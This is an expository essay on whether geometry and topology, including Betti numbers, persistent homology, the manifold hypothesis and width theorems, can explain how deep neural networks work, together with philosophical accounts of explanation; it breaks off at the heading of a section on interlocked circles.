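# Can Geometry and Topology Explain Deep Learning?

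## The shapes in and around a neural network

Geometry and topology are the branches of mathematics that study shape. Since the 2010s, some mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have used them to try to explain why deep neural networks, the systems behind current image recognition and language models, work as well as they do. Engineers can inspect every number and operation in such a network, but they don't have a description short enough for a person to grasp that also explains the network's behaviour. The researchers propose that such a description can be given in terms of shapes.

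### How a network computes and learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each thing the photograph could show. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming list x by a table of weights W and adds a second list b to give Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Without activation functions, a network with many layers could do no more than a single layer, because a chain of affine maps is itself an affine map.

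A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so a set of such lists can have a shape. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The list that a layer produces for an input is the *representation* of that input at that layer, so a layer with 128 units represents each photograph as a point in 128-dimensional space. The last step of a classifier can only separate the classes with a flat cut, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more, so the earlier layers have to rearrange the points until a flat cut can separate the classes.

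The weights and offsets of all the layers are the network's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training is a search for parameter values that give a low error. A loss function combines the errors on the training examples into one number, and stochastic gradient descent changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a random batch of examples. *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson, 2018) notes that the search is often slow and occasionally gets stuck in a local optimum. The real goal is a network that generalises, which means that it also does well on inputs outside its training set.

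### Four objects with a shape

**The data.** Most points in that 10,000-dimensional space are images that look like television static. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space and are thought to lie on or near a lower-dimensional curved surface called the *data manifold*. Its shape bears on how a network can learn from a feasible number of examples. The number of examples needed to cover a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension, and many researchers credit part of deep learning's success to the low dimension of real data, according to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026).

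A network's **representations** of a set of inputs form a new cloud of points at every layer. Researchers follow this cloud from layer to layer, hoping to learn what the network does to the data between the raw pixels and the final flat boundary that separates the classes.

**The linear regions.** A ReLU unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. Take a network with one input x that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). For negative x the result is 0, between 0 and 1 it is x, and beyond 1 it is 2x − 1. The input line falls into three parts, and on each the network computes one fixed affine function. These parts are its *linear regions*. With many inputs the regions are many-sided blocks that fill the input space without gaps. Their number and arrangement bear on how complicated a function a network of a given size can compute. (A tanh network has none, because the tanh curve is nowhere straight.)

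**The parameter space.** Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in this space. Giving each point a height equal to the training error at that setting produces a surface called the *loss landscape*. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and only has to turn the input 1 into the output 1, has a squared error of (ab − 1)². The error is zero along the whole curve ab = 1, so the lowest ground is a valley with no single deepest point. Large networks have such valleys in many dimensions. Many settings can fit the training examples, and researchers study the landscape to find out why training tends to reach one that also works on new inputs.

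### Rings, discs and Betti numbers

Stretching a rubber sheet with a flat ring and a disc drawn on it changes the shapes' lengths, angles, areas and curvatures, which are *geometric* properties. But the ring keeps its hole, and the disc never gains one. A property is *topological* if it survives every continuous deformation that can be continuously reversed. Such deformations exclude tearing the sheet, glueing parts of it together or crushing it flat.

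The mathematician Gunnar Carlsson made the case for looking at data this way in *Topology and Data* (2009). He observed that in physics, theory often determines how to measure distance, whereas in biology, researchers choose a measure of similarity because it seems reasonable, and nobody knows how far to trust the larger distances. A finding that survives stretching depends much less on that choice. However, topology discards information about size and distance. Two clusters that almost touch have the same topology as two that are far apart, though a classifier is far safer with the second pair.

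*Betti numbers* count topological features of a shape. β0 is the number of separate pieces, β1 the number of independent loops around a hole, and β2 the number of enclosed cavities.

| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (the hollow surface) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surface of a doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The sphere has β1 = 0 because any loop drawn on it can slide and shrink to a point. Its one cavity is the space inside. In Carlsson's example, the letters A and B are each in one piece, but A has β1 = 1 and B has β1 = 2, so no permitted deformation turns one into the other. Shapes with the same Betti numbers can still differ, as a ring and a circle do, because only the ring has width.

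### Finding a hole in a handful of points

Data come as separate points, which have no loops. *Persistent homology* is a method for estimating the pieces and holes of the underlying shape.

In a simple example, six points lie on a circle of radius 1, with gaps between neighbours of 40, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80 degrees. A ball grows around each point, all at the same speed, and together the balls cover a region that starts as six pieces. Two balls meet when their radius reaches half the distance between their centres, so the closest pair merges first, at radius 0.34, leaving five pieces. Four pieces remain at 0.42, two at 0.50, when both 60-degree gaps close, and one at 0.57. This last piece is a bent chain. Its ends meet at 0.64, so a loop forms around an empty middle and β1 goes from 0 to 1. The balls keep growing until they reach the centre at radius 1 and fill the hole, and the loop disappears.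 The method records the loop as the interval from 0.64 to 1. The complete list of such intervals, for pieces, loops and cavities, is the *barcode* of the data.

The method keeps all the scales because any single scale can show the wrong holes. Ghrist's survey of the method, *Barcodes*, illustrates this with points scattered over a ring. Small balls leave accidental gaps between neighbouring points, and balls large enough to close those gaps nearly fill the real hole as well. Ghrist called it a mistake to ask which scale is optimal. Features that last over a long range of scales count as signal and short-lived ones as noise, but how long is long enough is a matter of judgement. Although a ring has only one hole, Ghrist read "one or two" significant holes from the barcode of his own coarsely sampled ring.

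In practice software does not track the balls themselves. It joins any two points that lie within a distance ε of each other, fills in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present, and does the same with higher-dimensional pieces. Mathematicians call the result a Rips complex. Counting its holes is linear algebra. Write ∂ₖ for the map that sends each k-dimensional piece to its boundary. Then

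βₖ = dim ker ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁,

or in words, the number of independent closed k-dimensional figures minus the number of those that merely enclose something solid. Three points joined by three edges give one closed figure, the outline of the triangle, and so β1 = 1. Once the software fills the triangle in, the outline encloses something solid and β1 drops to 0.

The shortcut can produce holes that are not there. One example is the six corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1. When ε reaches 1.73, every pair of corners is joined except the three opposite pairs, and the filled triangles form the surface of an octahedron. The software then detects an enclosed cavity, even though the points all lie in a plane. Ghrist cites a result of the mathematician Vin de Silva that any hole lasting while ε grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, is also present in the region that the balls cover. The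 true loop meets this condition because it lasts from ε = 1 to 1.73, but the false cavity vanishes at ε = 2, after ε has grown by a factor of only 1.15.

### The manifold hypothesis and its tests

A manifold is a shape that, up close, looks like flat space of the same dimension around every point. The *manifold hypothesis* is the conjecture that real data, although represented as very long lists of numbers, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Something like this is plausible for photographs, because when a lamp moves slowly across a scene or an object slides sideways, the picture traces a continuous curve through the space of images. Text can't change continuously in this way, because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another.

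The manifold hypothesis rules out almost nothing unless it limits how sharply the surface can bend, because a smooth curve that bends sharply enough can pass through any finite set of points. Tests therefore limit the bending, usually by setting a minimum *reach*, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A sharply curved surface has a small reach. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives a test for a specified reach but leaves the values of key constants open. According to *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025), nobody could run the test for this reason.

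Robinson and his co-authors built a test that can be run in practice and applied it to language models. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a d-dimensional manifold, that count grows like r to the power d, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope at a distance below the reach is evidence against a manifold. If the slope increases with distance, the test also rejects a fibre bundle, a more permissive structure that roughly allows one dimension close up and a smaller one further out.

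The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 for Pythia-6.9B, and 40 and 33 of 32,016 for Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B. That is about one token in a thousand, though the abstract calls rejections frequent. A threshold of 0.001 would produce about as many false alarms by chance in vocabularies of that size. The result therefore depends on the correction for multiple testing that Robinson and colleagues report, after which the smallest p-value for each model is still below one in a million. A few real exceptions are enough to refute a claim about every point, but they do not show that most of the space is irregular. The estimates of local dimension are perhaps stronger evidence. In GPT-2, at short distances, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter 531 or more, whereas a single manifold has the same dimension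 everywhere.

The study has limits, most of them stated in the paper. It sets the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, the rejections may reflect sharp curvature rather than a break in the surface. The study predicts that a model will respond less stably to prompts that contain irregular tokens, but it leaves the experiment to others. It tests only the embeddings, before the first layer processes them.

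Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accepts the result for the embeddings but proposes that the later layers gather their representations onto a smooth manifold. In six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, small by present standards, he estimated the manifold's dimension at 1 to 3 per cent of the dimension of the surrounding space and found curvature consistent with smoothness. The low estimates are weak support for his proposal, though, because other recent work casts doubt on them.

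Schulte and Rügamer's objection rests on a theorem. Almost every layer in use is a Lipschitz map, meaning it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a sheet into a line but cannot spread a line out into a sheet, so the true dimension of the representations can never rise from one layer to the next. Yet the usual estimators, which compare distances between near neighbours, show a rise through the early layers of both image networks and language models, so they cannot be measuring the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely follow how evenly the variance of the representations spreads over many directions. They add that a finite vocabulary yields only separate points, whose dimension in the strict sense is zero at every layer. For language models, the manifold can therefore only be an idealisation of how the points look at some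 chosen scale.

The choice of scale strongly affects estimates of dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) estimated the dimension of nouns and of prepositions inside the model Qwen3-8B, from 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer. This doesn't show that nouns carry richer meanings, because the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. With 25 words in each class and 400 samples per word, the order reversed. The estimate at each point is based on its k nearest neighbours. If each word has more than k samples, these neighbours can all be the same word in other sentences, and the estimate describes the spread of one word's uses. With fewer samples per word, the neighbours include other words, and the estimate describes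 the vocabulary. For N samples of n different words, the switch begins at n = N/k, which here is about 78 words for k = 128.

Several groups have turned to weaker hypotheses. One is the union of manifolds, in which each class of images has its own surface, possibly of a different dimension. Another is the stratified space, which joins pieces of different dimension, like a sheet of paper with a thread hanging from it. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) reports that the embedding space of language models fits a collection of such pieces better than one smooth surface. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) recommends the stratified space as the most reasonable substitute, but notes that no method can yet determine the exact arrangement of the pieces from noisy points. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes a manifold only within small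 neighbourhoods of related meaning. This assumption supports arguments about local directions and curvature, but not arguments that depend on the overall shape, such as the number of holes.

### Where the programme came from

Topological data analysis, the field set out in Carlsson (2009), at first had nothing to do with neural networks. One of its prominent early examples used about eight million 3×3-pixel patches from photographs of outdoor scenes. The link to deep learning came in Christopher Olah's blog essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). Olah wrote that it is hard to see how a trained network gets its results or what went wrong when it fails, and he proposed watching what each layer does to the data. If the manifold hypothesis holds, he wrote, a classifier's task is fundamentally to separate tangled manifolds. He used topology to argue that networks with too few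 units per layer cannot untangle some of them.

A few years later, Carlsson and Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson applied topological data analysis to the internal states of image networks and found patterns that agreed with the earlier results on photographic patches. A second aim of their paper was to use the geometry of a data set's features to design better networks. Design is also the main aim of the fields now called geometric and topological deep learning, which build networks for data with symmetries or with relations among its parts, such as molecules. Such a network may work very well even if its users can't explain why.

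Other authors made explanation their main goal. Dong and Zhou (2019), in *Geometrization of deep networks for the interpretability of deep learning systems*, pictured a network as a path through a space of transformations and the best network as the shortest such path. They proposed that this picture might solve interpretability. They supported it with a list of analogies to physics and to the matching of medical images, but these analogies do not yet predict what any particular network will do. Magai and Ayzenberg (2022), in *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning*, used experiments to trace how training simplifies the shape of image data from layer to layer, and presented the work as a contribution to explainable AI.

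Explainable AI had the more practical aim of giving people who use an automated system, or live with its decisions, reasons for its outputs that they can understand and check. A doctor wants to know what in a scan led to a diagnosis, and an applicant wants to know why the bank's software refused the loan. Magai and Ayzenberg instead describe what happens to thousands of images as a network learns to sort them.

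## What would count as an explanation

Suppose a hospital uses a network that sorts chest scans into healthy and diseased. "Why does it work?" can then stand for at least five questions:

1. Why does a network with this architecture succeed or fail on this kind of data? (The architecture is what engineers fix before training, such as the number of layers, the number of units in each and the activation function.)
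2. Why do trained networks like this one generalise to new scans?
3. How does the network compute its answer from the pixels?
4. Why did it label this particular patient's scan as diseased?
5. Why do its internal representations have the shapes they have?

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sorts explanatory questions by what needs explaining and which facts explain it. A shape can play either role. If networks whose representations form a ring also tend to do well on new data, the ring might help explain why they generalise. One can also ask where the ring comes from, and the reason might lie in the data or the training procedure. Detecting a ring is not enough to explain why a network generalises or why the ring formed.

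What counts as an explanation also depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. In an example that Räz adapts, asking why Adam, rather than someone else, ate the apple is different from asking why he ate the apple rather than something else. Large networks often have so many parameters that one would expect them to overfit, which means fitting the accidents of the training examples and doing badly on new ones. Someone who asks why networks generalise may want to know why they don't overfit, or why one network generalises better than another. A property that all trained networks share might explain the first but can't explain the second.

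### Causes, constraints and mechanisms

Most philosophers of science hold that to explain something is to describe its causes in an appropriate way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*. Mathematics often helps describe those causes. For example, astronomers use it to work out why Halley's comet takes 75 years to complete an orbit, though gravity is what keeps the comet on its path. Philosophers disagree about cases in which mathematics seems to explain something without describing a cause.

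The philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation identifies what would have made the outcome different. A falling barometer reading reliably precedes a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm. A drop in air pressure does explain it, since without the drop there would have been no storm. Philosophers call this relation *counterfactual dependence*.

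The push on the needle is an *intervention*. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes Woodward's four conditions on interventions and adapts them to neural networks. In simplified form, they require an intervention to change the supposed cause, override whatever else normally sets that cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. The third condition is especially hard to meet with shapes. To remove a hole from a cloud of representations, an experimenter has to move points, which also changes the distances between them. If the network then behaves differently, the change in distances may be responsible rather than the removal of the hole.

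Marc Lange, another philosopher, describes a kind of explanation that needs no cause. In his example, a mother tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, whatever her mood or method. Lange calls this an *explanation by constraint*. The arithmetic makes her failure necessary in a stronger sense than any causal law could.

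Buijsman gives an example from machine learning, a 2016 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose a disease is more common among women than men, and a test gives each person a probability of carrying it. Apart from special cases, such as a test that is never wrong, any test has at least one of three faults. Its probabilities may be systematically too high or too low for one sex. Healthy people of one sex may get higher probabilities on average than healthy people of the other, or the same may happen among carriers. Nobody can remove all three faults with a better architecture or more data, so the theorem explains why engineers who fix one keep running into another.

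A *mechanistic* explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does and how they work together. It is the obvious kind of explanation to seek when asking how a network computes its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for units, or groups of units, that do a recognisable job, then trace how these combine to produce an output.

### The bridges of Königsberg

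Kostić (2022), in *Topological Explanations*, proposes a general account of how topology explains. On this account, the fact that *a* has the property F topologically explains why *b* has the property G if and only if four conditions hold:

- (T1) *a* has F, and F is a topological property.
- (T2) *b* has G, and G is an empirical property.
- (T3) If *a* had had a different property F′ instead of F, *b* would have had G′ instead of G.
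- (T4) That *a* has F is an answer to the question why *b* has G.

Often *a* and *b* are the same thing, as in the classic example of the bridges of Königsberg. A river divided this Prussian town into four land masses, and seven bridges connected them. The townspeople wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Nobody managed it, and in the 1730s the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why.

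Each time a walker passes through a land mass, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A land mass where she neither starts nor finishes must therefore have an even number of bridges. Only the start and the finish can have an odd number, so a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once is impossible if more than two land masses have an odd number. In Königsberg the numbers were 5, 3, 3 and 3, all odd, so the walk is impossible there.

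In Kostić's terms, *a* and *b* are both the town with its bridges. F is the property of having four land masses, each with an odd number of bridges. It is topological because bending or lengthening a bridge doesn't change it. G is the fact that every attempt at the walk fails. T3 holds because removing any one of the seven bridges would leave only two land masses with an odd number, and the walk would become possible. T4 depends on the question being asked. The odd numbers are a good answer to why every attempt failed, but not to why a particular walker gave up at the fish market.

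T3 needs some care even here. The obstruction guarantees failure, but with six bridges a walker *could* succeed and might still fail by picking a bad route. This difference is easy to miss with neural networks. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, applies the schema to one of Olah's small networks, which has too few units to separate two classes. He writes that with enough units the network *would* classify the data accurately, but topology shows only that it *could*, because training still has to find the right weights.

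Kostić uses "topological" mainly to mean patterns of connection. His main example is a disease that spreads quickly because the population is a small-world network, in which a few links between distant groups make the path between any two people short. If the same people had contacts only among their neighbours, the disease would spread more slowly. Rabiza extends the term to the holes and pieces of a data set, so his examples include both the wiring diagrams of networks and the shapes of their data and representations. Kostić notes that putting a geometric property in the place of F in the schema gives a geometrical explanation and leaves the other conditions unchanged.

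### Rabiza's argument from complexity

Rabiza's case for topology starts from the limits of the mechanistic approach, which he had worked on earlier in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). A mechanistic explanation needs parts that can be studied more or less separately. He argues that in a large network, the behaviour of each component often depends on so many others that the number of combinations becomes unmanageable. He illustrates the scale with GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Researchers have found mechanisms in toy models, but this doesn't guarantee that they can take a large model apart in the same way.

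Topological properties belong to a network or a data set as a whole, and researchers can describe them without first dividing the system into parts. Many different arrangements of parts can have the same topology, so one topological claim may hold for many networks. Rabiza expects topological explanations to be easier to follow because they involve fewer variables, though he leaves open how much this helps in practice.

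How well large networks resist decomposition is an empirical question, but Rabiza supports his premise with a general philosophical argument about highly connected systems rather than measurements of networks. Progress in mechanistic interpretability could therefore undermine it. Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that topological explanations succeed where mechanistic ones fail. The entanglement that makes it hard to isolate a component also makes it hard to change one topological property while leaving everything else alone, and T3 requires evidence about such a change. Rabiza acknowledges this difficulty and, where no clean intervention is possible, would accept other support for T3, such as simulations, several lines of evidence that agree, plausible reasoning about how the system functions, or a mathematical proof. A proof can replace an experiment if its assumptions hold,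 but plausible reasoning is weaker support because it is often wrong about complicated systems.

His clearest case is Olah's network, which has only a few units. He says himself that its wiring is so simple that the topology and the causal structure coincide. A network this simple can be analyzed part by part, so nobody needs topology as an alternative.

Rabiza then checks a series of published studies against the schema, and most fall short. A few are supported by a proof, or by an experiment in which researchers edited the input and the network changed its prediction. In another, researchers built a certain shape into a network and performance improved. This shows that the shape can help, but not that a network which has learned the shape would do worse without it. Others report only correlations, or a dependence that exists because the programmers wrote the classifier that way. Rabiza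 calls such cases "candidate explanations". He still concludes that the topological approach can answer a broad range of why-questions where traditional approaches falter. His own review supports the more cautious conclusion that it might do so once someone has shown that the behaviour depends on the topology.

### Does the mathematics do any explaining?

The philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski would object to an earlier step in the argument. In *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2021), he argues that if explanations rest on what depends on what in the world, mathematics cannot supply any. Someone who claims that the failed walks depend on a theorem has to say what sort of dependence this is, and he considers the difficulties insurmountable. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, he adds that people who don't believe mathematical objects exist have the particular problem of explaining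 how a dependence among such objects could be a dependence in the world.

According to Kuorikoski, supposed mathematical explanations are really something else. Some are mechanistic explanations in abstract terms. For example, one could say that the position of the Königsberg bridges is a physical fact, which Euler described without the irrelevant detail. Others redescribe the phenomenon in a way that makes it easier to reason about. They give us what Kuorikoski calls "formal understanding", a better grasp of our own tools of reasoning rather than of the world.

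Kostić has a partial reply, because T3 requires us to suppose a change only to the town, not to mathematics. We can suppose, for example, that Königsberg had six bridges. The failed walks then depend on where the bridges stand, which is the kind of dependence in the world that Kuorikoski demands. The philosopher Philippe Huneman's rival account requires us to suppose that a theorem is false, and Kostić considers it an advantage that his own does not. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to suppose a theorem false, and Kasirzadeh (2021) argues in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* against theories of mathematical explanation that rely on doing so.

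Kuorikoski could accept this and still deny that the theorem itself explains anything. The remaining disagreement matters little to the study of neural networks. If a hole in the data prevents a narrow network from separating two classes, engineers need to know that the hole matters. They should then try a wider network, whether the theorem or the physical arrangement it describes explains the failure.

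### Topology or mechanism

Kuorikoski thinks a mechanistic explanation can be given in abstract terms, which brings him close to the philosophers Kostić calls "mechanistic imperialists". They hold that a pattern of connections explains something only as part of a description of a mechanism, and some deny that it explains anything. Kostić counts himself among the "autonomists", who think that topology sometimes explains independently of any mechanism. The two positions can be hard to separate, as the disease example shows. Small-world structure accounts for how fast the disease spreads, but a mechanist can answer that the links in the network are contacts between people, through which the infection passes.

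Two of the mechanists, Carl Craver and Mark Povich, argue that mathematics can't give an explanation its direction. Causes explain their effects and not the other way round, but a mathematical inference often works in both directions. If a tourist in some other town crosses every bridge exactly once, it follows that at most two of the town's land masses have an odd number of bridges. Her walk doesn't explain why the bridges are arranged that way. Craver and Povich conclude that some causal or similar relation in the world has to set the direction.

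In *The Directionality of Topological Explanations*, Kostić and Khalifa (2021) reply with examples from neuroscience, where researchers combine maps of the anatomical connections between brain regions with maps of the functional ones. They argue that how researchers use the two maps together shows that relations in the world are often irrelevant to an explanation's direction. In the schema, T4 excludes the tourist's walk because the walk doesn't answer the question of why the town has those bridges. Excluding the walk is right, but a mechanist will want to know why, and T4 alone doesn't give a reason.

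Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on something more concrete, the fixed order in which a neural network's software runs. He grants that counterfactuals about networks can also go from output to input, and points to programs that calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. But training comes before use, and the input passes through the layers before the output appears, so a change at one step can affect only later steps. By this reasoning, the representation of a scan in the tenth layer can help explain the network's answer, but not vice versa.

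The order of the steps is less helpful for questions about generalisation. Suppose the shape of the training images' representations predicts the error on new images. The network doesn't use those representations when it processes a new image. The parameters determine both the shape and the error, so the shape may predict the error without explaining it, as the barometer predicts the storm. Buijsman also accepts that the order of execution can't give explanations by constraint a direction, because a theorem such as the one about fairness doesn't refer to any sequence of steps. He suggests that different kinds of explanation get their direction from different sources.

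Some philosophers see no need to choose between topology and mechanism. Lauren Ross argues that a topology can be causal when its connections stand for causal interactions, as in a map of a cell's signalling pathways, and Kostić agrees. Rabiza also accepts mixed cases but maintains that in his examples topology "does the explanatory work". He adds in a footnote that the topological property has to make a difference to the behaviour. This makes part of the dispute testable. If topology explains the behaviour, networks with the same relevant topology but different internal mechanisms should behave alike, and if they don't, the explanation needs the mechanism as well.

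### Natural phenomena and mathematical objects

Philosophers developed most of these accounts for natural phenomena such as storms, comets and epidemics. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez doubts that they carry over to neural networks. He is replying to Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that four established accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, however complex, just as they do to natural phenomena.

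One of the four accounts explains an event by deducing it from general laws. For a neural network, Erasmus and his co-authors replace the laws with the full list of weights. Páez objects that laws are general, whereas a list of weights describes one artefact, made for one purpose. He also rejects mechanistic explanation, arguing that a network's units pass each other numbers rather than physical quantities, so there is "no genuine mechanism" to describe. The computer's circuits are physical, but different runs of the same program can use different circuits, and he sees no way to match their activity to the network's operations.

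Some of Páez's claims go too far. He writes that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers because nobody has direct access to them. This is often true for outsiders who use a company's model over the internet, but anyone who has the parameter file can read every weight. His objection to mechanisms also depends on a strict definition that requires physical parts. Mechanistic interpretability researchers can change a unit's output and observe the effect on the answer, whether or not the unit meets that definition.

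Páez has fewer objections to accounts like Woodward's, because counterfactual dependence doesn't require physical laws or mechanisms. Kostić's schema relies on the same relation, so the main part of Páez's criticism doesn't apply to the topological approach. Páez would give up the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which people demonstrate by using a system successfully, for instance by repairing it or predicting what it would do in other circumstances. He doesn't require everything that leads to understanding to be strictly true. Geometry could meet this standard more easily, since a smooth manifold that fits the data only roughly could still give engineers useful understanding. But they would have to make correct predictions, including about what happens when they change something, and a correlation between a shape and good performance doesn't enable them to do that.

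Buijsman also denies that networks are physical mechanisms, but he draws a different conclusion, proposing that they are mathematical objects and therefore call for mathematical explanation. Training fits a function to data, and a function is a mathematical object. He argues that software in general is a specification that many machines can carry out. If a faulty chip produces a wrong number, the machine has failed to follow the specification, but the specification hasn't changed. On this view, nothing inside a network strictly causes anything, but experiments are still possible. Buijsman restates Woodward's four conditions without the word "cause" and finds that a change to the input, the data set or an internal part of the network can satisfy them. The easiest way to find out what such a change would do is to make it and run the program again.

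This proposal weakens Kuorikoski's objection, because it's less mysterious for one mathematical fact to depend on another than for a walk through a town to depend on one. But it fits awkwardly with Kostić's schema, because T2 requires G to be an empirical property. If a network is a mathematical object, its output for a given list of numbers is a mathematical fact, like the result of a sum. The network's accuracy in a hospital is still empirical, because it depends on which patients come in and what is wrong with them. So any explanation of that accuracy has a mathematical part and an empirical part. For example, a proof can establish that a certain network cannot separate a disc from a ring around it, but only data can show whether healthy and diseased scans are arranged that way.

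### Four tests

Philosophers on different sides of these disputes can agree on much of the evidence a claim about shapes needs, and four tests cover most of it.

1. **Are the premises true of the network in question?** Theorems often concern idealised networks. Räz says that these give "how-possibly" explanations, which show how something could come about, as opposed to "how-actually" explanations. His examples include an early theorem that a network with S-shaped activation functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. In early results of this kind, the number of parameters had to grow exponentially with the size of the input to get a good approximation, and the proofs didn't use the methods by which engineers train networks. They show that a suitable network exists, but not how a real one came to do its job.

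2. **Does changing the shape change the behaviour?** The best evidence is an experiment that adds the shape to some networks and removes it from others. A proof can serve instead, provided that the network meets its assumptions. If the shape itself needs explaining, the experimenter has to change the data or the training and see whether the shape changes.

3. **Does some simpler quantity account for the link?** Measurements of shape can reflect something more ordinary, as when Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates of dimension closely follow the spread of variance. A correlation between a shape and good performance might come from the size of the network, the length of training or the distance between the classes. To find out, researchers can compare networks that are alike in that quantity and check whether the shape still predicts anything.

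4. **Does the answer fit the question asked?** Suppose that someone proves that no network below a certain width can separate two kinds of scan. This explains why an engineer's narrow network keeps failing, however long she trains it. It doesn't explain why wider networks do well on new patients, and it gives a patient no reason for the label on her own scan.

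## Theorems about what a network cannot do or must do

### One unit or two

In the smallest example from *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, the data are points on a line. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with one hidden unit computes σ(wx + b), where σ is the activation function, and labels x by comparing the result with a threshold. Tanh and ReLU are *monotonic*, meaning that their output never falls as their input grows. The unit therefore preserves or reverses the order of the points, though it may merge some of them. A stays between the two halves of B, so no threshold can separate A from B. Adding more one-unit layers doesn't help, because a chain of monotonic functions is monotonic.

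Two ReLU units are enough to separate A from B. If one computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), they bend the line into an L in the plane, with A around the corner and the halves of B towards the ends of the two arms. The two outputs add up to |x|, which is at most 1/3 on A and at least 2/3 on B, so the line where the sum is 1/2 separates the classes. *Origami in N dimensions* (2022) describes folding like this into unoccupied dimensions as the main way feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next, make classes separable.

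A single unit also succeeds if its activation function is |x|. The unit folds the line at zero so that the two halves of B overlap, and a threshold at 1/2 then separates B from A. The number of units therefore explains the failure only together with the monotonic activation function.

### Do n-dimensional data need n + 1 units?

In the plane, Olah's example is a disc of radius 1/3 inside a ring from radius 2/3 to 1. He argued that a network needs a layer of at least three units to separate them. From the two examples, Rabiza infers that n-dimensional data sets cannot be classified without n + 1 units in the hidden layer. This is false in general, and the claim needs a premise about how the classes lie relative to each other. For example, one unit can separate two discs side by side in the plane, and one unit that adds up all the pixels can sort 10,000-pixel photographs into bright and dark.

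Even n + 1 units are not always enough. Suppose five intervals on a line (n = 1) belong to classes B, A, B, A and B, in that order. The output of a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units has at most three straight pieces, so it crosses a threshold at most three times, but separating the five intervals requires four crossings. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, proved a related limit for inputs of any dimension n. Almost every network with a single hidden layer of n + 1 ReLU units has *decision regions* (the sets of inputs that it assigns to each class) with at most one bounded piece. Separating two patches of one class in the plane, each surrounded by its own ring of the other class, therefore requires more than three units or more than one hidden layer.

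Rabiza's use of Kostić's schema also requires the number of units to be a topological property. He counts a property as topological if it survives every transformation that preserves the relevant structure, and rearranging a wiring diagram doesn't change how many units it has. In the stricter mathematical sense the number is not topological, because adding a unit in the middle of a connection changes the number without changing the diagram's topology. The width of a layer has a better claim to being topological, because it is the dimension of the space that contains the representations, and dimension is a topological invariant, as *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) points out.

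Still, the unit that computes |x| has the same width and wiring as the monotonic unit that fails. The failure depends on the width of one, the monotonic activation function and the position of A between two parts of B. Changing any of these can remove the failure, so each is part of the explanation.

*A Topological Framework for Deep Learning* (Hajij and Istvan, 2020) uses a standard result of topology to show that classes can always be separated by a continuous function if they are closed sets with no points in common. For such classes, the limits come from the restricted set of functions that a narrow network can compute, not from the data. Hajij and Istvan also prove one such limit. If the first layer has fewer units than the input has coordinates, its weight matrix W sends some nonzero vector v to zero. Suppose one class is a ball around the origin and the other is a thick shell around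 that ball. The line through the origin in the direction v passes through both classes, and the first layer gives every point on that line the same representation, so no number of later layers can separate the classes.

### Two interlocked circles

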